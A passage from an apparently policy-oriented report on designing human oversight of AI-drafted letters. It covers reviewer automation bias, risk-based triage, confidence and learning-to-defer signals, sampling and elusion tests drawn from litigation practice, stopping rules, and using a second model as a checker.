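The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, but still did markedly worse when the advice was wrong. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped, but it clearly was not enough. Training on the errors a particular system makes seems more promising than general lessons about AI, and Biro and colleagues called for research into which errors language models are likely to make and when. The agency could show its caseworkers real letters with wrong deadlines and have them practise finding the mistake, which would take each person perhaps a morning.

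Rotating reviewers between tasks is a reasonable response to declining vigilance, but none of the experiments with generated output described here tested it. Rotation is easy to arrange if caseworkers have other work to alternate with, so an agency can try it and compare the share of errors reviewers catch early and late in a shift. Caseload caps, discussed in the previous section, address the same problem by limiting how much each person reviews.

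Reviewers also have to act on the errors they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* often recognised a bad AI score without changing their own rating, which did no harm because their own rating was usually better. In an approval queue, failing to act would do harm, because a draft that a caseworker doubts but doesn't change or reject still goes out. She may let it through because rejecting it requires a written reason while approving it takes one click, or because her manager counts the letters she completes. Training in spotting errors would not have helped the Polish employment advisers whose managers forbade overrides.

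*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An agency that wants caseworkers to find errors should therefore judge them on accuracy, count time spent on a justified rejection as work done, and make rejecting a draft about as easy as approving it. These changes add little or no time per draft, but the queue will move more slowly if caseworkers reject more drafts.

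### Ben Green's case against mandatory oversight

Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies algorithms in government, sees the low detection rate as a reason to distrust the whole policy of requiring human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and cites evidence that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. If so, Green argues, the policies fail to protect the public from a flawed algorithm and also make it easier to adopt, because officials can answer criticism by pointing to the person who checks its output. When the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

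Later research supports parts of this. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites Green for the finding that oversight often becomes "procedural rather than substantive". Laux and Ruschemeier see a related weakness in the AI Act, which makes providers responsible for addressing automation bias although many causes of that bias lie with the deployer. They add that the duty would be hard to enforce, because for many decisions nobody can establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

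Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution rather than have people leave algorithms alone. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification.

One reply to Green is that oversight can be designed and tested like any other part of a system. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treat it as a policy that an organisation chooses. Their method tries different rules for when a person steps in, selects the one that reaches a target reliability with the least human review, and then tests it on cases not used in the selection. If no rule reaches the target, the system does not qualify. They applied the method to 16 AI systems that audit clinical records. Two were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent,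 but to reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and the other 29.6 per cent.

This provides some of the evidence Green asks for, and it shows that organisations can set the amount of review by testing instead of guessing. But the result is reliable only if the test's assumptions about reviewers are accurate. If an organisation assumes that its reviewers correct every faulty case they see, but they correct only a third, the system will pass the test and still fail in use. A convincing test has to include real reviewers working at their normal pace.

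Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the AI Act should refer to current research on automation bias. That would at least make it harder to defend oversight arrangements that experiments have shown to fail.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what organisations will do with a bad result. Green's criticism applies fully to an agency that never measures how many errors its caseworkers catch, or that finds they catch one third and keeps citing their approval as a safeguard. It applies much less to an agency that publishes the figure and stops using the tool for letters that need a higher detection rate.

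## Deciding which outputs a person must review

When reviewers cannot read every draft properly, the organisation has to choose which ones they read. Triage is the set of rules for making that choice. The organisation first decides how much review each use of its AI tool needs. If a use does not require a person to review every output, the organisation then decides which outputs a person will review.

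### Grading each use by risk

An organisation can work through its uses in four steps:

1. List each use separately. A benefits agency that "drafts letters" may really have three uses: acknowledgements, explanations of a payment, and refusals.
2. Grade each use by how much harm a plausible error could do, whether the organisation could undo it, how many people one error would reach, and how likely someone is to notice it later.
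3. Assign a form of review. Approval beforehand suits uses where an error could do serious harm that nobody can undo, or that would come to light too late. In alert-triggered review, outputs that a rule or signal flags wait for a person and the rest take effect, which suits moderate harm. Review afterwards suits errors that are cheap to correct and likely to surface.
4. Check the assigned reviews against review capacity. If approval needs more hours than the reviewers have, produce fewer outputs and leave the grade as it is.

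The harm and reversibility criteria are widely shared. Singapore's framework ties approval to both, and DPEX Network's *Part II*, an article for compliance professionals, lists risk, autonomy, reversibility and potential harm. The number of people affected matters because one faulty text may go to thousands. The chance of noticing an error later is also important, since later review only helps if somebody finds the error in time.

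The table grades three hypothetical uses: a retailer's marketing copy, the same retailer's refund decisions, and a hospital's letters to patients about their treatment.

| Use | Harm from a plausible error | Can the organisation undo it? | People affected by one error | Will someone notice later? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing copy on a website | Usually low | Yes, by editing the page | Possibly thousands | Probably, if a price is wrong | Afterwards |
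| Customer refunds | Moderate | Wrong refusals yes, overpayments less easily | One, unless the system misreads a policy | Refused customers complain, overpaid ones rarely do | Alert-triggered |
| Clinical letters | Possibly severe | Not if the patient has already taken the wrong dose | Usually one | Perhaps only when the patient becomes ill | Approval beforehand |

Some marketing copy needs a stricter grade of review. An email to 50,000 customers is worth approving before it goes out, because the retailer cannot recall it and checking it takes no longer than checking a letter to one person. Copy that makes a health claim is also worth approving in advance.

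For refunds, the retailer could flag payments above £200, refusals that mention a dangerous product, and repeated claims from the same account. It should also flag a sudden change in the share of claims the system refuses, because this may mean the system has misread a policy and is repeating the mistake.

The clinical letter needs the most review even though it affects the fewest people. An organisation should therefore not average the four grades, because three mild grades could hide a severe one. Requiring a reviewer's approval is not enough for these letters, since the doctors who edited AI-drafted replies to patients missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. The hospital also needs to give reviewers the patient's record and time to consult it.

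Grading the risk of each use depends on judgment, and two managers may disagree about what harm is plausible. If they write down their reasons, others can challenge them more easily. The State of Oregon requires the documentation for each AI use case to include clear requirements for human review. Managers should settle the grades before they look at the volume of outputs, or they may underestimate a use's risk because the review queue is long. Where the law requires a person to review every output, that duty applies whatever the grade.

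### How organisations divide the work in practice

Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, studied how eight organisations, some in regulated sectors and some not, put human oversight of generative AI into practice. Their qualitative analysis found three recurring arrangements:

- In AI recommendation, the system produces an output and the end user verifies it.
- In AI-supported work, people do the core of the work and the system contributes at structured checkpoints.
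- In AI-led workflows, the system carries out a sequence of steps while people supervise at certain gates and handle exceptions.

The hospital's letters would fit the first arrangement if the treating doctor verifies each draft, and the refund system would fit the third. The second is easy to overlook because the person writes and the system assists, so nobody has to check a finished text they did not produce. It may be better than approval for letters with serious consequences.

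Ozturk and Hartzel link six characteristics of a task to the oversight arrangement organisations consider workable, and use them to explain why uniform oversight fails. If caseworkers at the benefits agency had to approve everything, they would spend as much time on an acknowledgement as on a refusal. The study supports grading oversight by use, but it records what organisations regard as workable, which may differ from what catches the most errors.

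MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026) reports that organisations using generative AI increasingly ask professional and technical workers to supervise its output. A caseworker who handles only exceptions sees mostly difficult letters, so a time allowance based on the average letter will be too short.

### What triage saves

The agency with 20,000 drafts a day shows how much selection can achieve. As before, 400 drafts are wrong, and twenty reviewers have time for 2,400 proper reviews of three minutes each, at which they catch 80 per cent of the errors they see. Suppose that triage puts 70 per cent of all the errors among those 2,400 drafts:

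errors that reviewers see = 400 × 0.7 = 280

errors that they catch = 280 × 0.8 = 224

errors that escape = 400 − 224 = 176

Of the 176 escaped errors, 120 are in drafts that nobody read and 56 are in drafts that a reviewer approved. The result depends heavily on the share of errors that triage captures:

| Share of errors among the 2,400 drafts | Errors caught | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
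| 12% (random selection) | 38 | 362 |
| 25% | 80 | 320 |
| 50% | 160 | 240 |
| 70% | 224 | 176 |
| 90% | 288 | 112 |

Hurried review of all 20,000 drafts catches 80 errors, or 20 per cent of the total. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors in the drafts selected by triage, triage does better when those drafts contain more than 25 per cent of all errors. Random selection would capture about half that share, so even fairly crude triage can beat hurried review.

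The calculation assumes that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors in the selected drafts. Chatrath and colleagues point out that the cases a policy sends to people may be systematically harder, which would lower the rate. More frequent errors could raise it, because almost one selected draft in eight would be wrong, instead of one in fifty, and people searching images miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common. If reviewers catch only a third of the errors they see, as the doctors did, triage that selects 70 per cent of the errors catches 93 and lets 307 escape. The break-even point then rises to 60 per cent if skimming still catches a fifth.

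The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. A letter with a 2 per cent chance of making someone miss an appeal may deserve review more than a letter with a 20 per cent chance of a misspelt name. To account for this, the agency can rank drafts by the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. The method of Chatrath and colleagues similarly lets an organisation set a limit on severe failures alongside its overall reliability target.

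### Signals for selecting individual outputs

To catch more errors than random selection would, the agency needs some indication of which drafts are wrong. It can use fixed rules, the model's confidence, disagreement between repeated answers, or complaints.

Fixed rules select outputs for review by type, such as every letter that refuses a benefit or states an appeal deadline. Suppose past checks show that 2,000 of the daily drafts state a deadline and that these contain half of all errors. Sending them all to caseworkers would put those errors before a reviewer and leave time for 400 other drafts. The rule needs no information from the model, and a manager can easily explain it to an auditor. But it cannot distinguish a good deadline letter from a bad one, and it becomes outdated if the tool starts making a different kind of mistake.

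The agency can gauge a model's confidence in two common ways. It can check the probability that the model calculated for each token, or small piece of text, in its output. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a low probability suggests that the corresponding piece of information may be false. The agency can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

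There is reason to be wary of either figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and evaluation reward models for guessing. Most tests give no credit for an uncertain answer, so a model scores better if it guesses, as a student does in an exam. A model that has learned to guess may state a wrong deadline as plainly as a right one.

In their test of clinical auditing systems, Chatrath and colleagues also measured how well each system's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the 375 cases used to choose the review policy, the systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71. The published accuracy figures imply that, for each system,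 the half of the cases with the lowest confidence contained between 56 and 70 per cent of its errors.

The benefits agency has time to review only 12 per cent of its drafts, and those would need to contain 70 per cent of all the errors, which is much harder. If the confidence scores of right and wrong drafts each follow a bell curve with the same spread, an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.71 would put roughly 17 to 34 per cent of the errors among those 2,400 drafts, a range that includes the 25 per cent needed to beat skimming. Capturing 70 per cent would take an AUROC of about 0.89. The clinical verdicts were wrong in 24 to 34 per cent of cases, whereas the letters are wrong in 2 per cent, so the signal may behave differently for them.

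Chatrath and colleagues found almost no correlation between a system's accuracy and its AUROC, which measures how well its confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Some systems gave too few different scores to rank their answers. Google's Gemini models gave confidence scores of 100 per cent on up to 73 per cent of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values. For that model, the only policy that met the reliability target was to send every case to a person. An agency that plans to use stated confidence should therefore check the spread of a tool's scores before buying it.

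Disagreement between repeated answers is another sign of uncertainty. The agency generates the same letter several times, and if one version gives the deadline as one month and another as three, it sends the draft to a caseworker. Two good letters can differ in wording, so the agency has to compare facts such as dates and amounts. Generating ten versions of each letter would also produce 200,000 texts a day.

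Agreement between repeated answers is a poor signal of correctness when the model is confident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested it on answers that two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-8B, gave with an average confidence of at least 0.95. It separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516. In versions of the models tuned to follow instructions, more than 68 per cent of the confident errors persisted across ten attempts.

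A different measure did better in the same test, scoring 0.686 and 0.732. It calculates how widely the model spreads its remaining probability over alternative tokens, even when it strongly favours one. This requires the model's detailed probabilities, which customers of a commercial service may not have.

Complaints come from people who know their own circumstances, and they take no reviewer time until someone files one. But they come only after the letter has taken effect, and only from people who notice the error. A claimant whose letter wrongly gives her three months to appeal has no reason to complain until the agency rejects her appeal as late. Complaints are most useful for setting new rules about which letters to review. If several claimants report the same wrong amount, the agency can send all letters of that type to a caseworker.

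The agency could combine the signals by using its rule for the 2,000 deadline letters and filling the other 400 places with the least confident drafts from the rest. With an AUROC of 0.68 and the same bell-curve assumption, those 400 drafts would contain about 17 errors, compared with about 4 if the agency picked them at random. Most of the benefit in this example still comes from the rule.

### Learning to defer

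A simple confidence threshold does not account for whether a person would do any better. If a case is hard for both the model and the caseworker, sending it to the caseworker may achieve nothing. Learning to defer addresses this by training a system to estimate whether the model or a person is more likely to be right about each case, and to assign the case accordingly.

Early versions could assign every case to the best reviewer, who would soon have no time left. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed a method called DeCCaF that takes limited capacity into account. Its inputs are past cases with their correct answers, one reviewer's decision on each, the cost of each kind of mistake, and the number of cases each reviewer can handle in a period. One model estimates the probability that the automatic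 decision is right, and another estimates this for each reviewer. An optimisation program then assigns a whole batch of cases at once:

maximise the sum, over all cases, of P(correct | case, decision-maker)

Each case must have exactly one decision-maker, and no reviewer can receive more cases than they have capacity for. When it trains the two models, the method gives more weight to cases where mistakes would do more harm.

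Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on simulated alerts about fraudulent bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4 per cent. It was significantly better than the alternatives in five of the six scenarios, but in the sixth the researchers could not establish that it was better than random assignment. In these tests, the automatic system and each analyst received about a tenth of the cases, whereas the agency's tool would handle 88 per cent of the letters without a person.

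A reviewer's capacity can also depend on how tired they are. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a method that decides whether to defer to a person based on the current case and how many cases that person has already handled in the session. It assumes that the person's accuracy first rises as they warm up, then falls along an S-shaped curve. The objective is to get as many cases right as possible while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits.

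In tests on four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate than four existing methods. Averaged over all ways of dividing the work between person and AI, it classified 74.0 per cent of images correctly on the largest set, compared with 71.0 per cent for the next best method. On the other three sets it led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. When the simulated person hardly tired, dividing the work was no better than giving it all to one of them, so the benefit depends on how quickly reviewers tire.

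The people in this test were also simulated, although Zhang and colleagues used one fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose rate of correct recall fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 consecutive mammograms. FALCON outperformed the other methods with that curve too. But it treats every case as equally tiring, which is unrealistic for letters that range from acknowledgements to refusals.

Both methods also choose who should sort a case into one of a few classes, whereas a caseworker reviewing a letter has to find and correct an unknown number of errors. To use either method, the agency would need many past letters with reliable records of what was wrong. For now, it is probably better off with simpler measures based on the same ideas, such as setting a daily limit for each reviewer, scheduling difficult letters early in the shift, and sending housing cases to caseworkers who know the housing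 rules.

### Confident errors and the drafts nobody selects

The main objection to triage by confidence is that the most dangerous errors may never reach a person. If a model outputs the same wrong deadline with high confidence every time, neither a confidence threshold nor a comparison of repeated answers will flag it.

Whether measures of uncertainty can detect an error depends partly on its cause. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) lists four causes. The measures can often detect errors caused by missing knowledge or weak reasoning, by too much randomness, or by a failure to stay faithful while generating the text, but they usually miss errors caused by false knowledge within the model. For example, a model that has learned another country's three-month deadline could repeat it in thousands of letters with low measured uncertainty.

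Published results for error detection may look better than they should. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) re-evaluated 14 detection methods on two language models and found that the methods mostly measured expressed uncertainty. They performed poorly on confabulation, one of the two kinds of confident wrong answer the paper distinguishes. Only 35 per cent of the recent research papers it covers define a hallucination as a confident error. A buyer should ask whether a supplier's figures include errors made with high confidence.

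Checking outputs against an outside source partly remedies this. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) explains that retrieval-based methods compare the output with external knowledge, unlike methods based on repeated answers. The agency could use a simple program to compare every stated deadline with the rules, which would flag the three-month deadline however confident the model was. This only works for facts the agency has thought to check and holds in a usable form.

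The agency also has to review some of the drafts that triage did not select. Suppose that half of the 400 errors are confident ones and that triage captures none of these but 70 per cent of the others. Reviewers then see 140 errors and catch 112, and 288 escape. This is still better than skimming, but an agency that believed triage was capturing 70 per cent of all errors would expect only 176 to escape. It could not learn how many errors triage missed from its records of reviewed drafts, because those records cover only the drafts that triage selected.

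A random sample of the other 17,600 drafts can show whether triage is missing confident errors. About 0.7 per cent of these drafts are wrong if triage works as planned, compared with about 1.5 per cent if it misses all the confident errors. The next section explains how large the sample must be to tell these rates apart.

The sample takes reviewing time away from the selected drafts. If the agency moves 200 of its 2,400 daily reviews to random drafts, and drops the selected drafts that seem least risky, it will miss at most about 19 errors it would have caught and catch perhaps one or two others. That is a real loss, but the agency has no sound way to improve its triage without the sample. If it adjusts its rules using only the errors reviewers find among selected drafts, it will only get better at finding the kinds of error it already finds.

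Random cases also help in judging reviewers. Alves and colleagues warn that a system may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose results then look worse than those of analysts with easier cases. They suggest periodically giving each analyst randomly selected cases to compare analysts fairly and to retrain the system as their performance changes.

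## Reviewing a sample of the outputs

By reviewing a random sample, an agency can estimate how often its drafts are wrong, including those its triage did not flag. If every draft has the same chance of selection, the share of drafts with errors in the sample is a fair estimate of the share among all drafts. Repeated samples also show whether the error rate is changing. But as the first example showed, reviewing a sample does not correct errors in the letters outside it.

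### How many outputs to read

The usual formula for the size of a random sample is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / E²

Here n is the number of outputs to read, p is the expected error rate and E is the acceptable margin of error. The factor z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, which means that about 19 in 20 samples drawn this way would give a range that contains the true rate. To estimate an error rate of 2 per cent to within half a percentage point, the agency needs:

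n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,012

This figure is for an unlimited supply of outputs. If there are only N outputs, the agency can divide n by 1 + (n − 1) / N, which makes the sample a little smaller.

| Drafts a day | Sample needed | Wrong drafts at 2% | Wrong drafts in the sample | Margin of error, in drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | about 2,620 | 400 | 52 | ±100 |
| 200,000 | about 2,970 | 4,000 | 59 | ±1,000 |
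| 2,000,000 | about 3,010 | 40,000 | 60 | ±10,000 |

With ten times as many drafts, the agency has to read only 13 per cent more drafts than before to estimate the tool's error rate just as precisely. But the tool also makes ten times as many errors, and the sample contains hardly more of them than before, so reviewing it corrects a much smaller share of the errors.

Even the smallest of these samples, 2,620 drafts, would take 131 hours to read at three minutes each, which is more than the 120 hours a day that the twenty reviewers in the example have between them. Reading 150 drafts a day and combining the results over a month of twenty working days is more realistic. That takes seven and a half hours a day, or 30 hours if reviewers do the twelve-minute check against the full file.

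Smaller samples give much less precise estimates. The experienced colleague in the first example found four wrong deadlines in 100 letters. The true error rate could plausibly have been from 1 to 10 per cent, or about 40 to 400 of the month's 4,000 letters.

The agency can test its triage with fewer drafts because it only has to distinguish between the two error rates given earlier for unselected drafts, 0.7 per cent if triage works as planned and 1.5 per cent if it misses the confident errors. In a random sample of 1,800 unselected drafts, which takes nine days to review at 200 a day, the agency would expect about 12 errors at the lower rate and 27 at the higher. If it takes 19 or more errors to mean that triage is missing the confident errors, it will be wrong about one time in twenty, whichever rate is the true one.

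### When the sample contains no errors

A tool can make errors even if a sample of its outputs contains none. If 1 per cent of the drafts were wrong, a random sample of 300 would still contain no errors about 5 per cent of the time. After finding no errors in 300 drafts, the agency can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below roughly 1 per cent. This is an example of the rule of three, which sets the upper limit at about 3 / n when a sample of n outputs contains no errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 law review article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues on searching for evidence in litigation, notes that such a limit is often more useful in practice than a single estimate.

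The rule also shows why plain sampling fails for errors that are rare and severe. Suppose one letter in 20,000 wrongly tells a claimant that her housing support has ended, so the agency sends one such letter a day. Reviewers who read 150 random drafts a day would take 133 working days, on average, to find one. To show that the rate is below one in 20,000, they would have to read 60,000 drafts without finding any, which is 25 days' work for the whole team.

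To catch errors like this, the agency needs a rule that a caseworker must review every letter ending someone's support before it goes out. Random sampling can still measure the more ordinary errors.

### Sampling risky groups more heavily

In stratified sampling, the agency divides the drafts into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. It can then read more drafts from the groups where errors are common or harmful.

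Suppose, as before, that a tenth of the draft letters state a deadline and contain half of all errors. One in ten deadline letters is wrong, compared with about one in ninety of the others. A simple random sample of 3,000 letters over a month would include about 300 deadline letters, enough to estimate their error rate to within 3.4 percentage points. If the agency instead reads 1,000 deadline letters and 2,000 others, that margin falls to 1.9 points, and the overall estimate also becomes slightly more precise.

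The agency must then weight each group's error rate by the group's share of all drafts. Reviewers would find about 100 errors in the 1,000 deadline letters and 22 in the 2,000 others, so the overall rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1.1%, or about 2 per cent. Pooling the two samples without weighting would give 122 errors in 3,000 drafts, or 4.1 per cent, which is twice the true rate.

The groups should match the decisions the agency has to make. Disney and other film studios are suing Midjourney, whose service generates images and video, for copyright infringement in California. In August 2026 the two sides agreed to sample the company's stored prompts and outputs separately for each character or group of characters. Minerva26's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026) explains that each character raises a separate question of infringement, so the two sides would not have been able to answer any of them with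 one sample of everything.

Each sample contains 385 items, the number the formula gives for a rate of 50 per cent (the least favourable case) and a margin of five points. The sample size is the same for a group of 50,000 as for a group of 50 million, but each additional group needs its own sample of 385. An agency with twenty types of letter would have to read 7,700 letters.

A standard sample size can also be too small for the question. Twigger's *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence* repeats an example from Lilith Bat-Leah, a specialist in electronic evidence. If a sample of 383 documents contains only eight of the kind being measured, the range around the estimate can run from 35 to 97 per cent. The agency would have the same problem if it used eight errors found in 383 drafts to estimate what share of errors its triage flags. According to Twigger, a usable answer could require between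 9,500 and 38,000 documents.

The Midjourney agreement also addresses the suspicion that whoever draws a sample will pick convenient items. The company runs each item's identifier through a hash function, which turns it into a fixed but unpredictable string. It then sorts the strings and hands over the items with the 385 lowest. It also provides a list of every identifier and its string, so the studios can repeat the draw and see how many items there were. An agency could select its letters in the same way, and an auditor could then confirm that no manager had left out unfavorable ones.

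### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers miss errors in a sample just as they do in a queue. At a detection rate of 0.8, a true error rate of 2 per cent appears as 1.6 per cent. If there are no false alarms, the agency can correct for this by dividing the observed rate by the detection rate. It has to measure the detection rate separately, and any uncertainty in that measurement carries over to the corrected figure. If the detection rate could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, an observed 1.6 per cent means a true rate between 1.8 and 2.3 per cent.

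False alarms push the estimate the other way, and when errors are rare they matter more. If reviewers also reject 1 per cent of the correct drafts, the observed rate is 2.6 per cent. With f as the share of correct drafts that reviewers wrongly reject, the correction becomes:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (detection rate − f)

It is simpler to have a second person check every draft that a reviewer marks as wrong, since there are fewer than a hundred in a sample of 3,000. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a similar procedure for lawyers, in which the people who check a sample do not know how the software classified each document. They then recheck the documents where they and the software disagree, and log every judgment they change.

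The rule of three needs the same adjustment. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors and find none in 300 drafts, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.25 per cent.

### How lawyers test what software discards

Parties to US lawsuits have used sampling for years to check software that selects which documents people see. During discovery, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests. There may be millions to search, so lawyers use search terms or a trained classifier to select those likely to be relevant and set aside the rest.

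Lawyers have good reason not to trust their impressions of how well their document searches work. In an experiment published in 1985 by David Blair and M. E. Maron, experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches were finding at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, when they were finding about 20 per cent.

The standard check is an elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the discarded documents. The share that is relevant is the elusion rate. For the agency, the discarded documents are the drafts that triage did not select, and the relevant ones are drafts with errors that nobody saw.

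A low elusion rate can be misleading. In one of Ahmadia and colleagues' examples, 10,000 of 500,000 documents (2 per cent) are relevant. Software selects 8,500 documents, and lawyers read 1,500 of the other 491,500 and find ten relevant ones. The elusion rate is only 0.67 per cent, but across the whole discard pile that is about 3,290 missed documents. The search has therefore found only 67 per cent of the relevant documents, a share known as recall. Because this estimate is based on the ten relevant documents in the sample, recall could be anywhere from 41 to 83 per cent.

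The agency's error rate among unselected drafts is likewise low, at 0.7 per cent, but those drafts contain 120 of the day's 400 errors. An elusion test also misses mistakes in the documents that people examined. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that such a test alone can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well. In the triage example, 56 of the 176 escaped errors were in letters that a caseworker had approved, so the agency should sample approved letters too.

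### What courts have accepted

In 2012, a US court approved the use of a trained classifier for document review for the first time, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. It told lawyers to design a process with appropriate quality control testing. Courts have since ordered tests when a search looked inadequate. In *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), a patent dispute, the court ordered one side to redo part of its search and then sample the documents it had left out. According to the law firm Sidley, the sample covered documents that matched no search term and documents that human reviewers had judged irrelevant.

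Courts have been reluctant to prescribe numbers. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the plaintiffs wanted samples with 98 per cent confidence and a margin of error of two points, which would require up to about 3,400 documents. OpenAI wanted 95 per cent and five points, which would require up to 385. The judge adopted neither proposal and ordered both sides to take reasonable steps to validate their searches, correct any problems and disclose their recall.

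Twigger reports in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review* that recall of 70 to 80 per cent has generally been defensible. Ahmadia and colleagues reject any fixed target, because the right level depends on what is at stake. The law requires a reasonable search in proportion to the case, and a lawsuit can usually proceed despite a few missing emails. But accurate letters to other people do not help a claimant who receives the wrong deadline, so the agency should not adopt the lawyers' recall figures along with their method.

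Two orders from the same federal court district in July 2026 show how this practice is changing with generative models. In *James v. Cerebras*, authors accuse a company of training its models on pirated books. Both sides agreed that if either used AI to decide which documents to hand over, that side would sample the documents the AI excluded, at 95 per cent confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. If more than 3 per cent of them are relevant, the parties must confer and take corrective measures. Twigger considers these terms demanding and points out that a two-point margin requires sampling about six times as many documents as the more common five-point margin.

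In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the company used a generative tool to make the final decision on each document, while people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of reviewers. According to *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026), the judge refused the request because the plaintiffs had pointed only to the number of documents, 204,444, and had not identified a specific deficiency.

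According to DLA Piper (2026), the plaintiffs did not challenge the use of the tool itself, so the ruling is weaker support for unreviewed AI decisions than it may seem. The ruling also makes it harder for the requesting side to show a deficiency, because the sample results it was refused are among the best evidence of one. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) concludes that parties who want these results should write them into their agreement at the start. An agency that buys a drafting service could likewise use its contract to secure the right to see the supplier's sample results and how the sample was selected.

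### When a sample result should stop the tool

The 3 per cent ceiling in *Cerebras* is a stopping rule, meaning a result agreed beforehand that requires someone to act. Many organisations that monitor AI seem to lack one. A participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody detected an anomaly. If managers decide what counts as a bad result only after seeing one, they will be tempted to explain it away, particularly when there is a backlog.

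Suppose the agency tolerates an error rate of 2 per cent and reads 150 random drafts a day, or 3,000 a month. It could adopt these rules:

| Result | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| One error that could cost someone their home | Hold all letters of that kind and search for similar ones already sent | Any reviewer |
| 9 or more errors in a day's 150 drafts | Pause the tool and look for the cause | The manager on duty |
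| One type of letter exceeds its own limit | Caseworkers write or approve that type | The head of the service |
| 76 or more errors in a month's 3,000 drafts | Pause the tool and reconsider its use | The official answerable for the system |

The thresholds allow for chance variation. At a true rate of 2 per cent, reviewers would find about 60 errors in a month, and 76 or more in only about one month in 40. If the true rate rose to 3 per cent, they would find at least 76 in more than nine months out of ten. The daily threshold would cause about one false alarm a year. It would almost certainly reveal a jump to 10 per cent on the first day, but would usually miss a doubling to 4 per cent, which the monthly count would detect. These figures assume that reviewers find every error in the sample. At a detection rate of 0.8, the monthly threshold should be about 62.

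The daily check protects more people if it happens before the letters go out. Lawyers usually test a search before they hand over the documents, so they can still repeat it. The agency could hold each day's letters until reviewers have read the sample of 150. Ordinary errors would still get through, but a sudden fault would delay the day's 20,000 letters rather than go out in them.

The people who can pause the tool should not be judged on how many letters it sends, and they cannot leave the decision to the supplier or the software. Under the *Cerebras* order, lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy and completeness of what they hand over, whatever tool they used. The EU's AI Act may also require the deployer of a high-risk system to suspend it, as described earlier.

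The agency also needs a rule for restarting the tool after a repair. It might require 300 correct drafts in a row, which would put the upper limit on the error rate near 1 per cent. But a tool with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent would fail that test almost four times in five, so a larger sample that allows a few errors would be fairer.

All these limits are rates, so the harm they allow grows with volume. If the agency starts producing 200,000 drafts a day and still wants no more than 400 wrong letters a day, it has to lower the limit from 2 to 0.2 per cent. To measure that rate with the same relative precision, to within 0.05 percentage points, it would need to read about 26,600 drafts a day, ten times as many as before.

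## Using AI to check AI output

By reading a sample, the agency can estimate how many of its letters are wrong, but it will find very few of the wrong ones. To find more, it can use a second model, an AI checker, to examine every draft. The technical literature often calls this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

### How a checker works

The checker receives the draft, the source material and a set of criteria. At the benefits agency, the source material would be the claimant's file and the rules. The criteria might be that the payment matches the file, the deadline matches the rule, and the letter explains how to appeal. The checker returns a score or a list of faults. A list is more useful to a caseworker, who can confirm in seconds a fault such as "the draft allows three months to appeal, but the rule allows one". Depending on the result, the agency's software releases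 the draft, returns it to the drafting model for repair, or sends it to a person.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies and describes three steps for setting up a checker: define the task and the scoring guide, configure the model, and compare its judgments with experts' judgments. Nearly all the studies relied on written instructions to the model. Only six had the checker retrieve outside evidence, such as guidelines or patient records, before it judged. One design splits a text into claims and labels each as supported by the patient's record, contradicted by it or not found in it. The agency could check its letters the same way, although this would not reveal what a letter leaves out.

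Checkers also have biases. They may favour the first of two answers, a longer answer, or fluent text with weak reasoning. Developers can reduce these effects by changing the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote them, and repeating the judgment.

### Assisting, selecting for or replacing the reviewer

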